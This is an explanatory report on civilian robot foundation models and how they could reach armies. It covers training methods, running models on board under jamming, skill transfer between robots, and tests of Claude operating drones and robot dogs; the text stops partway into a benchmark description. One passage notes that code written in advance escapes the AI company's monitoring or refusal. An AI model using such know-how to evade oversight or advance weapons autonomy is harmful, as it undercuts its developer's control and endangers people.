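# Civilian robot foundation models in military use

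## How robot foundation models work and how they can reach armies

A robot foundation model is a large AI program that turns camera images and instructions into robot movement and can be adapted by engineers to new tasks and new robots. Companies and university laboratories developed most of these models for civilian jobs such as folding laundry, clearing tables and packing boxes. Armies also use robots to carry supplies, clear mines, watch an enemy and fire weapons, and anyone can download much of the civilian technology. It is harder to establish what armies have adopted. The answer depends on the part of the technology in question, since a robot dog, a language model and a research paper reach armies in different ways. It also depends on what happens to a model's civilian training, including its safety training, when someone retrains it.

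The central part of such a system is its *policy*, the trained program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Engineers long trained a separate policy for each robot and each task. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, so one policy can cover many tasks. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the field from RT-2 onward. RT-2 had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most models from 2025 and 2026 have 3 to 7 billion, and a newer group has fewer than one billion and runs on consumer graphics cards. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest VLA, released in November 2026, as the company's most capable.

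Roboticists call a particular robot body, with its own sensors, joints and controls, an *embodiment*. Examples include a bench-mounted arm, a four-legged robot and a drone. Some models work with several embodiments. NavFoM, a navigation model in Kadam and Parsa's survey, covers four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars.

### From web pages to motor commands

Developers build a VLA from a vision-language model, which is pretrained on images and text from the web and can answer questions about a picture. They start with this pretrained model, called the *backbone*, because it already links words to objects far more broadly than any robot dataset could.

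The US company Physical Intelligence followed this recipe for its model π0, described in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). It started with PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and added 300 million parameters for an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements. It then trained the model on about 10,000 hours of recordings from seven robot set-ups doing 68 tasks, together with Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of data from 22 robots. Most of this data consists of *demonstrations*, recordings of a task done correctly, usually by a person who steers the robot. The last stage is *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a new purpose. *DM0* (2026) describes much the same sequence for another model, which was trained on web and driving data, then on data from many robots, and finally on data from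 a small set of target machines.

The robot stages rest mainly on imitation. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the usual loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\ell$ is the instruction, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has sensed up to moment $t$, and $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at that moment. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.5, that moment adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9, it adds 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters to make the demonstrated actions more probable. The expression contains no term for the purpose of the task, so the same code can train a policy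 to load a dishwasher or a mortar, provided that someone has recorded demonstrations of the task.

A policy trained only on clean recordings is brittle. Black and colleagues point out that high-quality data contains few mistakes and therefore few recoveries from them, so they trained on broad, uneven data first and on curated data afterwards. Their company's newer model also learns from failed attempts. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, then set the quality label to 5 whenever they ran the robot.

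The older way to get movements from the network is to treat them as words. RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divide the range of each movement into bins and output the bin numbers as *tokens*, the units in which a language model writes text. This method reuses the language model as it stands, but it is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time.

Most frontier systems now use *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and nudges them, over a few steps, into a plausible sequence of actions. In training, the program takes a real sequence $A$ from a demonstration and some random noise $\varepsilon$, and blends them into $A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real sequence). The straight line from the noise to the real sequence has direction $A - \varepsilon$. A network $v_\theta$ learns to predict that direction from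 the blend and the robot's current observation $o$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o) - (A - \varepsilon)\right\rVert^2$$

(Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with their own rule for generating actions.) On the robot, the program starts from fresh random noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the predicted direction. This works better than predicting a single average action when a task has two good solutions. If half the demonstrators went left around a vase and half went right, the average path goes through the vase, but a flow-matching model can produce either demonstrated path.

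Much of this technology is open to anyone. A model has *open weights* if its developer has published its parameters for others to download, run and change. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Adapting a model to a new task can take little data, and Kadam and Parsa cite several works that did so with about 50 demonstrations. However, just attaching an untrained action expert can damage what the backbone learned from the web, and experiments are needed to determine whether safety behaviour survives fine-tuning.

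### Planning one second ahead

π0 outputs its actions in *chunks* of 50. On a robot that carries out 50 actions per second, a chunk lasts 50 ÷ 50 = 1 second, so the policy plans one second ahead and no further. On a slower arm that takes 20 actions per second, a chunk of 50 would last two and a half seconds.

Robots usually replan before finishing a chunk. Ai and colleagues ran 15 or 25 of the 50 actions in each π0.7 chunk before replanning, so most of their robots got a new plan every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) notes that running more of each chunk makes motion smoother and requires fewer calls to the model, but slows the robot's reaction to changes. A vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour and replanning every half second would cover five metres between plans.

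The model also takes time to compute each chunk of actions. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes a way to compute the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. π0.7's training included simulated delays of up to 12 actions, or 240 milliseconds at 50 actions per second.

Many research robots send their camera images to a powerful computer elsewhere and receive chunks of actions back. If the radio link fails, the robot can carry out only what remains of its last chunk, at most one second in the π0 example, before it must stop or fall back on a simpler program. Military robots have to expect such failures. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) describes heavy electronic jamming on current battlefields, which can be countered with more autonomy on the platform itself or with a connection that resists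 jamming, such as a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind a drone. Without such a connection, the whole policy has to fit on the robot. Splitting the policy between the robot and a remote computer helps with a poor link, but not with a permanent loss of connection. AsyncVLA, a navigation system with a large model on a workstation and a small one on the robot, tolerates delays of up to six seconds.

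The papers that introduce VLAs give little evidence on whether the models can run on a robot's own computer, but direct measurements are more encouraging. Kadam and Parsa found that every model whose developers named the hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud, except that robot-mounted computers ran the small on-board half of split systems. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs on a Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer compact enough to mount on a robot. One call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Ten of the 19 configurations (one model ran in two versions) produced actions fast enough for a controller that executes 20 per second, without optional speed-ups, which together made the model π0.5 about seven times faster. Model size explained little of the difference in speed. The slowest model, VLA-0, has 3.8 billion parameters,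 fewer than π0.5, but it writes out its movements as 208 tokens, one by one.

*RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) estimates, assuming 40 percent efficiency, that running π0.5 five times a second comes close to or exceeds the limit of the older Jetson AGX Orin, and that running it ten times a second far exceeds it. By the same calculation, the Orin could probably run the model twice a second, but the robot would react more slowly. According to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), the power used by on-board computing can shorten a robot's operating time by up to about 45 percent, while a nearby server can respond up to three times faster.

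Commercial developers also want robots that work offline, for their own reasons. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an On-Device model that runs without a network and adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples. A robot that keeps following a VLA under jamming is therefore technically feasible today. Xu and colleagues measured speed on a simulated tabletop task, giving every model the same view, so their figures don't show whether such a robot would do anything useful.

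### The shortage of robot data

The web holds enormous quantities of text and pictures but almost no records of which motor commands produced which movement. According to Stanford University, developers train language models on trillions of tokens (15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3), while the largest robot datasets hold about a million episodes, or recorded attempts at a task.

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) measures the gap between robot data and the data behind large vision-language models in years. A talk abstract hosted by NYU explains that the figure comes from converting the words and images used to train a large vision-language model into the time they represent, which totals on the order of 100,000 years. π0's 10,000 hours of robot data come to a little over one year. The comparison is loose, since a model does not learn the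 same things from an hour of text and an hour of robot motion, and the conversion rate is a convention. But the gap is about five orders of magnitude, so it would remain large even if the estimate were far off.

Developers make up for the shortage of real robot data with human video and simulation. GR00T N1.7 uses 20,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore while working, and Qwen-VLA, another recent model, uses 7.2 million simulated movement sequences. Stanford University warns that simulation takes less effort but is less faithful to the real world and still needs real data for calibration.

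An army that wants to train its own policy faces the same shortage, probably in a worse form. Black and colleagues describe the earlier public datasets as mostly simple work, such as moving objects and opening drawers. Driving a tracked vehicle through mud and shell holes is very different. The shortage makes a civilian model an attractive starting point, but the benefit is uncertain because it depends on how well skills transfer from one embodiment to another. Armies do have one source of data that civilian laboratories lack. Soldiers already steer many ground robots by remote control, and if the driver's commands and the vehicle's camera images are recorded and kept, they are demonstrations in the sense defined above.

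### What can change hands

Four things can pass from civilian developers to an army: the robot body, the general backbone, the trained action model, and the data, along with the methods and people behind it. An army can acquire any one of these without the others, and each kind of transfer leaves different traces.

Robot bodies are much easier to document than software because people order, ship and eventually photograph them. A tender may name the product, and a wreck may still carry a serial number. But bodies are poor evidence about AI. Stanford University points out that robotics and AI do not always go together, and a four-legged robot on a parade ground may well be running its maker's walking program with a soldier at the controls. Showing that a civilian foundation model moved with the body would require knowing what software was on board.

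Developers can get a general backbone as a file or through an account with a company that runs the model on its own servers. Downloading open weights leaves no public record, and installing them does not change how a vehicle looks. Evidence of military use therefore comes mostly from research papers, tenders and company statements, and occasionally from a demonstration with a named model. A backbone can also control a robot without being turned into a VLA. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 models control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code, whereas a VLA would output the actions itself. Military developers can use either approach, and start-ups such as Scout AI in the United States work with general models. A report that an army uses a language model, even on a robot, does not show whether the army has a learned policy for robot movement.

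The trained action model is the most specific of these things and best fits the description of a civilian robot foundation model in military use. If its weights are open, it is as hard to trace as a backbone. A paper or code repository may name the version its developers started from. Otherwise, an investigator would need to obtain the weights and compare them with the published ones. Use of a closed model leaves records with the company that runs it. Since October 13, 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a test programme upload data, fine-tune its models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. The company keeps the weights, the account records and the uploaded data. Outsiders cannot read those records, but a regulator or a court might be able to. Cloud service also requires a working link, so it suits a depot better than a front line where signals are jammed.

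The movement of data, methods and people is public but hard to interpret. Open X-Embodiment pooled more than a million recordings from 21 institutions, and research papers publish their loss functions. In *What are VLAMs doing to Robotics?*, published by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the economist Simone Vannuccini traced more than 8,500 citations of the field's founding papers. He found that company laboratories, often together with universities, made most of the early breakthroughs, while public institutions dominated the later development and spread. Citations, authors' affiliations and employment histories can show this kind of movement in some detail, but they show the transfer of know-how rather than the use of a model. An engineer at an arms company who reads the π0 paper and writes a flow-matching policy from scratch has gained a great deal from civilian research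 without using any of a civilian model's parameters, so no licence on the weights would apply.

### Supply, reconnaissance and weapons

Military use covers jobs that have little in common. Stanford University lists robots that carry ammunition, water and medical supplies or bring back the wounded; robots that clear mines and improvised bombs; drones and ground robots for surveillance; and armed systems, from ground vehicles with guns or grenade launchers to small drones that explode on their target. Civilian models suit some of these jobs better than others. Handling a suspicious package resembles the tabletop work that most VLAs were trained on. Supply runs and patrols require navigation, which fewer VLAs are built for. Kadam and Parsa's survey of manipulation, navigation and humanoid control does not include selecting and attacking a target, and a developer would have to add that capability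 from elsewhere.

The same hardware can fall into more than one category, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Stanford University's list includes uncrewed ground vehicles, land robots with no person aboard, both as supply carriers and as gun platforms. The same policy can steer such a vehicle along a track whether it carries water or a machine gun. A contract for a supply robot is therefore not evidence of an AI-controlled weapon, though the driving software it pays for could later be used on one. A photograph of an armed robot doesn't show who or what chooses the target, since a soldier may be steering and firing it by remote control.

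## Laboratory experiments on transferring skills between robots

An army that starts from a civilian robot foundation model hopes to collect less data of its own. Whether this works depends on *cross-embodiment transfer*, an improvement in one robot's performance from training on data from other robots. To measure it, researchers train one policy on recordings from the target robot alone and another on the same recordings plus data from other robots, then run both on the target robot. Many striking robot results lack the first policy, so a high success rate shows that the robot can do the task but not whether the other robots' data helped.

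### Open X-Embodiment and the RT-X models

A public collection that later helped to train π0 made this comparison possible on a large scale. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories and converted them into one format. The collection has more than a million recordings of 527 skills, made with 22 robots that include single arms, two-armed machines and four-legged walkers. The content is less varied than one might expect from those numbers. Most of the skills are forms of picking something up and putting it down, and many of the objects are food, utensils and appliances. The Franka, a research arm, appears in by far the most distinct scenes. DROID, another large open dataset, has 92,000 recordings of 86 tasks, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* chapter (2026).

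The experiments used nine of the robots, all of them arms, because the collection was still growing when the team trained its models. To use one network for all nine, O'Neill and colleagues gave each arm the same input and output format. The network received a written instruction and recent images from one camera, and returned seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The team did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers could produce very different motions on two arms.

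The researchers trained a small model, RT-1-X, with 35 million parameters, and a large one, RT-2-X, with 55 billion, which was built on a vision-language model. They ran 3,600 trials on six robots. Data from the other robots helped a great deal where a laboratory had only a small dataset. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own model on four of five such datasets. Its mean success rate was 50 percent higher in relative terms (for example, 60 percent instead of 40) than that of either the laboratories' models or RT-1. Because RT-1 is an identical network trained on each dataset alone, this is good evidence that the extra data made the difference.

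Where the target robot already had plenty of data, the results were much weaker. On Google's own robot, RT-1 succeeded in 92 percent of trials and RT-1-X in 73 percent. The team attributes this to the small network being unable to absorb so much varied data. The paper also states that the large RT-2-X outperformed RT-1 in these settings, but its figures support this in only one of three. RT-2-X scored 50 percent against 40 at Stanford, tied at 30 percent at Berkeley, and scored 91 against 92 on Google's robot. The gain at Stanford is hard to attribute to the other robots' data, since RT-2-X was also over a thousand times larger than RT-1 and had learned from the web.

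In a cleaner test, the team asked Google's robot to perform tasks involving objects and skills that had been recorded on a small arm, the WidowX, but not on Google's robot. These came from Bridge, one of the pooled datasets. The team also tested each version of the model on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings.

| Model and training data | Skills recorded only on the WidowX | Unfamiliar objects and surroundings |
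|---|---|---|
| 55 billion parameters, Google's robot only | 27.3% | 62% |
| 55 billion, all nine arms | 75.8% | 61% |
| 55 billion, all except Bridge | 42.8% | 54% |
| 5 billion, all nine arms, backbone pretrained on the web | 48.7% | 47% |
| 5 billion, all nine arms, no web pretraining | 0% | 1% |

Data from the other arms raised success on the missing skills by 48.5 percentage points. Without Bridge, the recordings from the one arm that had performed those skills, the gain was 33 points smaller. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on Bridge, and the rest came from general experience with other arms. This suggests that a civilian dataset is most useful to a military developer if it contains tasks close to the intended one. A million recordings of kitchen objects may add little to a robot that has to clear a minefield.

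O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test robots with very different sensors or joints, or robots that were new to the model, and that they offer no rule for predicting when data from one robot will help another.

### Wheels, legs and rotors

*Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (Doshi, Walke and colleagues, 2024) covered robots with much more dissimilar bodies. Its model, CrossFormer, learned from about 900,000 recordings of 20 types of robot body. With one set of parameters, it controlled single arms, a pair of arms, wheeled robots, a walking four-legged robot and a small quadcopter. CrossFormer has a common central network and separate output layers for different kinds of robot, so the machines don't need a shared format. An arm receives hand movements, a wheeled robot receives *waypoints* (positions to head for next) and a walking robot receives joint positions.

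CrossFormer roughly matched policies trained separately for each robot, and did better than earlier methods that forced all robots into one format. However, the team found no significant positive transfer between robot bodies. One network could hold many skills without interference between them, but hours of arm data did not make the quadcopter noticeably better at flying. A single model can therefore "run on" arms, vehicles and drones even if each machine has learned almost entirely from its own kind of data.

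Results for navigation are more encouraging. In 2023, Shah, Sridhar and colleagues published the General Navigation Model (GNM), which they trained on 60 hours of driving by six different robots. It compares the current camera image with an image of the place the robot should reach, and outputs waypoints. It needs no satellite positioning, but someone has to collect images of the route beforehand. Policies trained on the mixed data outperformed those trained on any single dataset, and the model worked on robots that were not in the training data, including a quadcopter. The team also found that varied training data made the policy more tolerant of degraded sensors and motors.

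GNM probably succeeded where CrossFormer did not because its robots share a much simpler problem. A wheeled robot and a slow drone can both head for a waypoint two metres ahead and slightly left, and each machine's own controller steers it there. Many military ground vehicles could use waypoints in the same way. That would help with supply runs and patrols along a known route, but not with training a robot arm to handle a mine.

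### Unfamiliar homes and a humanoid with little data

Physical Intelligence tested whether π0.5, the 2025 successor to π0, could get a wheeled robot with two arms to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes the robot had never entered. The company recorded about 400 hours of such robots at work in roughly 100 homes, but these recordings supplied only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web.

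The company then tested the robots in three real homes that were absent from the training data. It also ran more controlled comparisons in mock homes, leaving out one source of training data at a time. Leaving out the data from other robots clearly lowered performance. Leaving out the web data made little difference to household chores, but the robots did worse when the instruction named a kind of object missing from the robot data. With about 100 training homes, the model performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than RT-X provides for large datasets. However, the company still needed 400 hours of data from the right type of robot, and the test kitchens were far more like the training kitchens than a trench would be.

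In a 2025 NVIDIA experiment, a pretrained robot model did nearly as well with a tenth of the demonstrations as a standard method did with all of them. The company fine-tuned the model, GR00T N1, which has about two billion parameters, on tasks for a GR-1 humanoid. It compared the results with those of Diffusion Policy, the standard method, which learned the same tasks from scratch. With all the demonstrations, GR00T N1 succeeded in 76.8 percent of trials on average and Diffusion Policy in 46.4 percent. With a tenth of the demonstrations, GR00T N1 succeeded in 42.6 percent.

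That is a large saving, but the comparison does not show how much of it came from other robots' data. NVIDIA pretrained GR00T N1 on a mixture of human video, simulation, generated video and recordings from several robots, including the same type of humanoid. GR00T N1 also used a different network from the baseline. The pretraining data would contain no recordings of an army's tracked vehicle, so the army would probably save less.

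### Gemini Robotics 1.5 and skills learned on another body

Google DeepMind designed a test closer to the military case. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the company trained a single model on three robots: ALOHA, a two-armed bench robot; a pair of Franka arms; and Apollo, a humanoid made by the US company Apptronik. The training data covered thousands of tasks on these robots, as well as text, images and video from the internet. The benchmark had 230 tasks, and the model controlled all three robots without further training for any of them.

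The team trained one baseline on a single robot's data and another on all three robots' data but without *Motion Transfer*, the team's new architecture and training method for finding what different robots' movements have in common. In each comparison, the team ran all the models in turn on the same robot, so that a change in the lighting or a worn joint would affect them equally.

In the transfer test, each robot attempted tasks that the team had recorded only on another robot. Models trained on data from one robot did poorly. The full model did much better, completing tasks rather than just making progress on them. ALOHA and the Franka arms each performed tasks recorded only on the other, and the humanoid carried out skills from ALOHA's data.

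The sources of the gain differed between the three robots. ALOHA already had a large dataset, and adding the other robots' data did little until the team also used Motion Transfer. The Franka arms, with a moderate amount of data, benefited from both the added data and Motion Transfer. The humanoid had very little data and gained the most from the other robots' recordings, but Motion Transfer added less. The team suggests that its method may work less well when bodies differ greatly. That is plausible, but the humanoid had both the most unusual body and the least data, so Motion Transfer might instead need more examples from the target robot before it can align anything. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with as much data for the humanoid as for ALOHA.

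An army's ground vehicle would resemble Apollo, the humanoid in this experiment, in having few recordings and an unusual body. But it would differ from the training robots much more than Apollo does, since all three of Google DeepMind's robots have two arms and worked on objects within reach.

The team mostly reports a *progress score*, which gives credit for partial completion. When the instruction is to pick up a Rubik's cube and put it in a white bag, the humanoid earns 0.5 for putting the wrong object in the bag. Partial credit is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but the same mistake would be a failure for a robot sorting live shells from spent ones. The paper also compares the new model with its predecessor, Gemini Robotics On-Device, but notes that the older model had less training data, so the size of that improvement does not measure transfer.

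### From the laboratory to a Mercedes-Benz line

Google DeepMind's 2026 models can do more, but the published results contain less evidence on transfer. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, controls a humanoid's whole body, including its legs. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates of 76.3 percent for picking objects from a shelf, 68.4 percent from a table and 45.7 percent from the floor. With five-fingered hands, the robot succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. Franka arms with two-fingered grippers did better, with a success rate of 89.6 percent on precise insertion.

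When introducing this model, Parada called transferring learned skills between robot bodies "incredibly difficult". The company says the On-Device version adapts in a few hours, with fewer than 200 examples, even to robots with different shapes and sensors. It makes this claim for two-armed robots, so the figure does not show how many examples a mine-clearing vehicle would need. The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026) reported a DeepMind director's view that robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who can adjust after one or two mistakes.

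Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than those of its baseline, depending on the type of task, with movements 20 to 30 percent faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, lists individual results. Success at closing a toolbox rose from 0 to 93 percent, at picking up pastries with tongs from 5 to 100 percent, and at folding trousers from 0 to 40 percent. (A rise from zero has no relative size, so the range of 30 to 100 percent must describe averages over groups of tasks.)

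The baseline's low score is also a reason for caution about the apparent improvement. It scored 0 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush, whereas Gemini Robotics 2 had scored 32 percent on a dustpan task with five-fingered hands in July. The tests must have differed in the robot, the set-up or the model, any of which could change the apparent improvement.

The best-known result comes from working car production lines, where Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from a bulk container and placed them in trays in the order the line needed them. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a separate reasoning model kept track of the job. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the trials took place in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany.

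According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line. These omissions make the success rate hard to interpret. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 87 and 99 percent; with 960 successes in 1,000 trials, the range would narrow to about 95 to 97 percent. The rate's meaning also depends on what counts as a trial. If 96 percent is the rate for a single bracket and a tray holds 20, the robot would fill a tray without error only 44 percent of the time (0.96 to the 20th power).

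The Mercedes-Benz trial is weak evidence of transfer. 智东西 quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of further training improved performance markedly, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. By his account, a few weeks of tuning can fit a general model to one narrow factory job, but a proof of concept with an unknown number of trials does not show that the robot is reliable enough for regular production. Google DeepMind has not published a comparison with the same model trained without other robots' data, so the contribution of that data is unknown.

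The preparation may be more transferable. Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, a general AI model, to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of practice runs in them, which helped robots adapt to new scenes and objects. The model also examined videos of failed attempts, proposed causes, and tested fixes in simulation and on real robots. An army could prepare a robot for a particular depot in the same way if it had access to a comparable model and could simulate the depot well enough.

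### Perception and language transfer better than movement

Civilian training may teach a robot to recognise what is in front of it, understand an instruction and produce the right movement. The evidence is strongest for the first two abilities. In the RT-X experiments, the two five-billion-parameter models in the table had the same network and robot data, and differed only in whether they started from a web-trained backbone. The model with the backbone succeeded in 47 percent of the trials with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, compared with 1 percent for the model without it. Adding data from more robots to the large model's training did not improve its result on the same test (62 percent before, 61 after). The ability to cope with unfamiliar objects therefore came from web pretraining, which agrees with what Physical Intelligence found when it left the web data out of π0.5.

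Movement skills also transfer, but mostly between similar robots. The successful cases mostly involve arms with grippers, robots that share a waypoint format, or two-armed robots doing similar work. The RT-X results don't fully isolate movement transfer, because the skills missing from the Google robot's data involved unfamiliar objects as well as unfamiliar actions. Part of the increase from 27.3 to 75.8 percent may therefore reflect better interpretation of the scene or the instruction.

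A model that reasons better about robot scenes does not necessarily control a robot better. In *RoboAlign*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) took several vision-language models that other groups had specialised for this kind of reasoning, turned each into a VLA in the same way, and tested them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Most of the specialised models did not produce a significantly better policy than the original model, and some produced a worse one. RoboBrain 2.0, which had the highest reasoning scores, produced the worst policy.

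Their remedy was to reward reasoning only if it led to the correct action. The backbone first writes out its reasoning and then a sequence of action tokens. If the demonstrated sequence has $m$ tokens and the first $k$ tokens of the model's answer match it, the accuracy reward is

$$r_a = \frac{k}{m}$$

A model that gets the first 15 of 20 tokens right scores 0.75, and correct tokens after the first mistake don't count. The full reward is the average of this score and a point for following the required format. This extra stage used less than 1 percent additional data and improved success by 17.5 percent on LIBERO and by 106.6 percent on a real robot, relative to backbones trained only on worked examples. The doubling on the real robot suggests that much of what a backbone has learned goes unused until training connects it to movement.

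*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the model made more progress on long tasks when it wrote short notes to itself before acting, such as an instruction to move the gripper left towards the clothes. The team argues that the backbone's command of language handles most of the difficulty, leaving the simpler step of turning a plain phrase into a motion.

How much a civilian backbone helps military developers depends on how the robot moves. A vehicle with a reliable autopilot needs a policy that can recognise a track, follow an instruction and pick a waypoint, and a civilian backbone should help with all of these. A machine that has to dig, lift or disarm needs new movements, and its developers will probably have to record most of them themselves. A higher score on questions about battlefield images would not be evidence that either robot moves better.

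### Mud, smoke and opponents

The tests on arms and humanoids took place in laboratories, homes and car plants. Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 1.5 with different backgrounds, lighting, textures and surrounding objects, and with instructions that contained spelling mistakes or were in other languages. These variations are useful, but the cameras still worked, the floor was stable, and the robot responded to commands as it had in training.

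Darkness and smoke degrade the images that reach the vision backbone, the part of the model that transfers best. The backbone was pretrained on web photographs, most of them taken in reasonable light by ordinary cameras. A thermal camera works in the dark, but its images look quite different, so the advantage of web pretraining measured in the RT-X experiments might shrink considerably. A developer could test this cheaply by repeating the comparison, with and without web pretraining, on thermal images.

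Mud causes a different problem, because it changes what a command does. On a firm floor, a given wheel speed produces nearly the same movement every time, but on a wet slope the vehicle may slide sideways or dig itself in. Often the camera image does not show this risk. Damage has a similar effect. A robot with a bent wheel or a stiff joint is effectively a slightly different embodiment from the one in the training data, and the RT-X experiments did not test new embodiments. GNM's tolerance of degraded motors is encouraging, although it was shown on small robots following waypoints.

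Jamming would have stopped some of these systems. O'Neill and colleagues ran RT-2 models on a cloud service and queried them over a network, so the robot that produced their strongest results could not have acted without a connection. A smaller model can run on board, but in the same experiments the version with five billion parameters scored only 44.4 percent on the skills from the other arm, against 75.8 percent for the version with 55 billion. Newer models of the smaller size are much better, so the gap today is probably smaller.

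Simulation cannot easily fill these gaps. While developing Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind ran more than 90 percent of its test episodes in a simulator, after checking that the simulator ranked models in much the same order as tests on real robots did. That check covered the company's own robots and indoor scenes. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review warns that simulations favour the situations their designers prepared for, and few designers have good recordings of a tracked vehicle on shell-torn ground to calibrate a simulator with.

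An opponent who adapts is the hardest condition to reproduce, because a success rate is reliable only if future situations resemble those tested. In a car plant, a policy that fails on 4 percent of brackets will keep failing on about 4 percent, and an engineer who notices that it struggles with reflections can move the lamp. But if a military vehicle mistakes a certain kind of shadow for a ditch, an enemy who notices can put that shadow across every road. The failure rate then depends on how quickly the enemy finds the weakness and how quickly the developers can retrain the policy. None of the benchmarks above includes a person trying to make the robot fail.

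## Tests of general-purpose AI models operating drones and robots

An army that buys a drone or a robot dog may not need a robot dataset. General-purpose AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 can operate such hardware by writing code and calling *tools* (functions in other programs), even though their developers did not train them as robot policies.

### Code instead of movements

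A general model can leave movements to the robot's existing software, whereas a VLA has to learn them from robot recordings. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes the interface of the Ryze Tello, a small consumer drone. A computer sends the drone short text commands over Wi-Fi, such as "takeoff", "forward 50" or "cw 90" (turn 90 degrees clockwise), and the drone replies "ok" or "error". The drone's own controller keeps it level and sets the motor speeds. The model needs a list of the commands and a way to see the camera image. It has already learned how to use such a list from text and code, so it can start without any robot demonstrations.

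A model can use such an interface in two ways. It can look at an image, choose a command, wait for the result and repeat. Or it can write a program in advance that reads the camera and sends the commands without further help from the model. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) describes an early example in which an AI model wrote all the code for a drone control station, which then operated a real drone in flight.

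Having a model write a robot's program in advance matters for military use because the finished program no longer needs a link to the model. It can run on a laptop or on the robot itself, even under jamming. If the model is closed, the AI company can monitor or refuse only the coding session, which may take place months before the flight.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much Claude helped people who were new to robotics. Eight of the company's researchers, split at random into two teams, tried to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude took about half as long as the other, and only that team made substantial progress towards a robot that fetched the ball by itself. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, could not do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

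Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

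These tasks were mostly software work, such as connecting to the camera and the laser range sensor, writing a manual controller and detecting the ball. The human teams were beginners, so the comparison does not show how the model would do against an experienced robotics engineer. Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but could not control the pushes well enough to bring the ball back, which requires noticing that the ball has rolled off course and adjusting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch the ball.

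Ilie and colleagues note that Anthropic had not made a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills. An army using general-purpose models would therefore probably benefit from each new generation without collecting robot data.

### Drone-Bench

Fetching a beach ball has little military value. For Project Pilot, in 2026, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, chose a task closer to surveillance: a small drone has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs turned this into a benchmark, Drone-Bench, with five sub-tasks:

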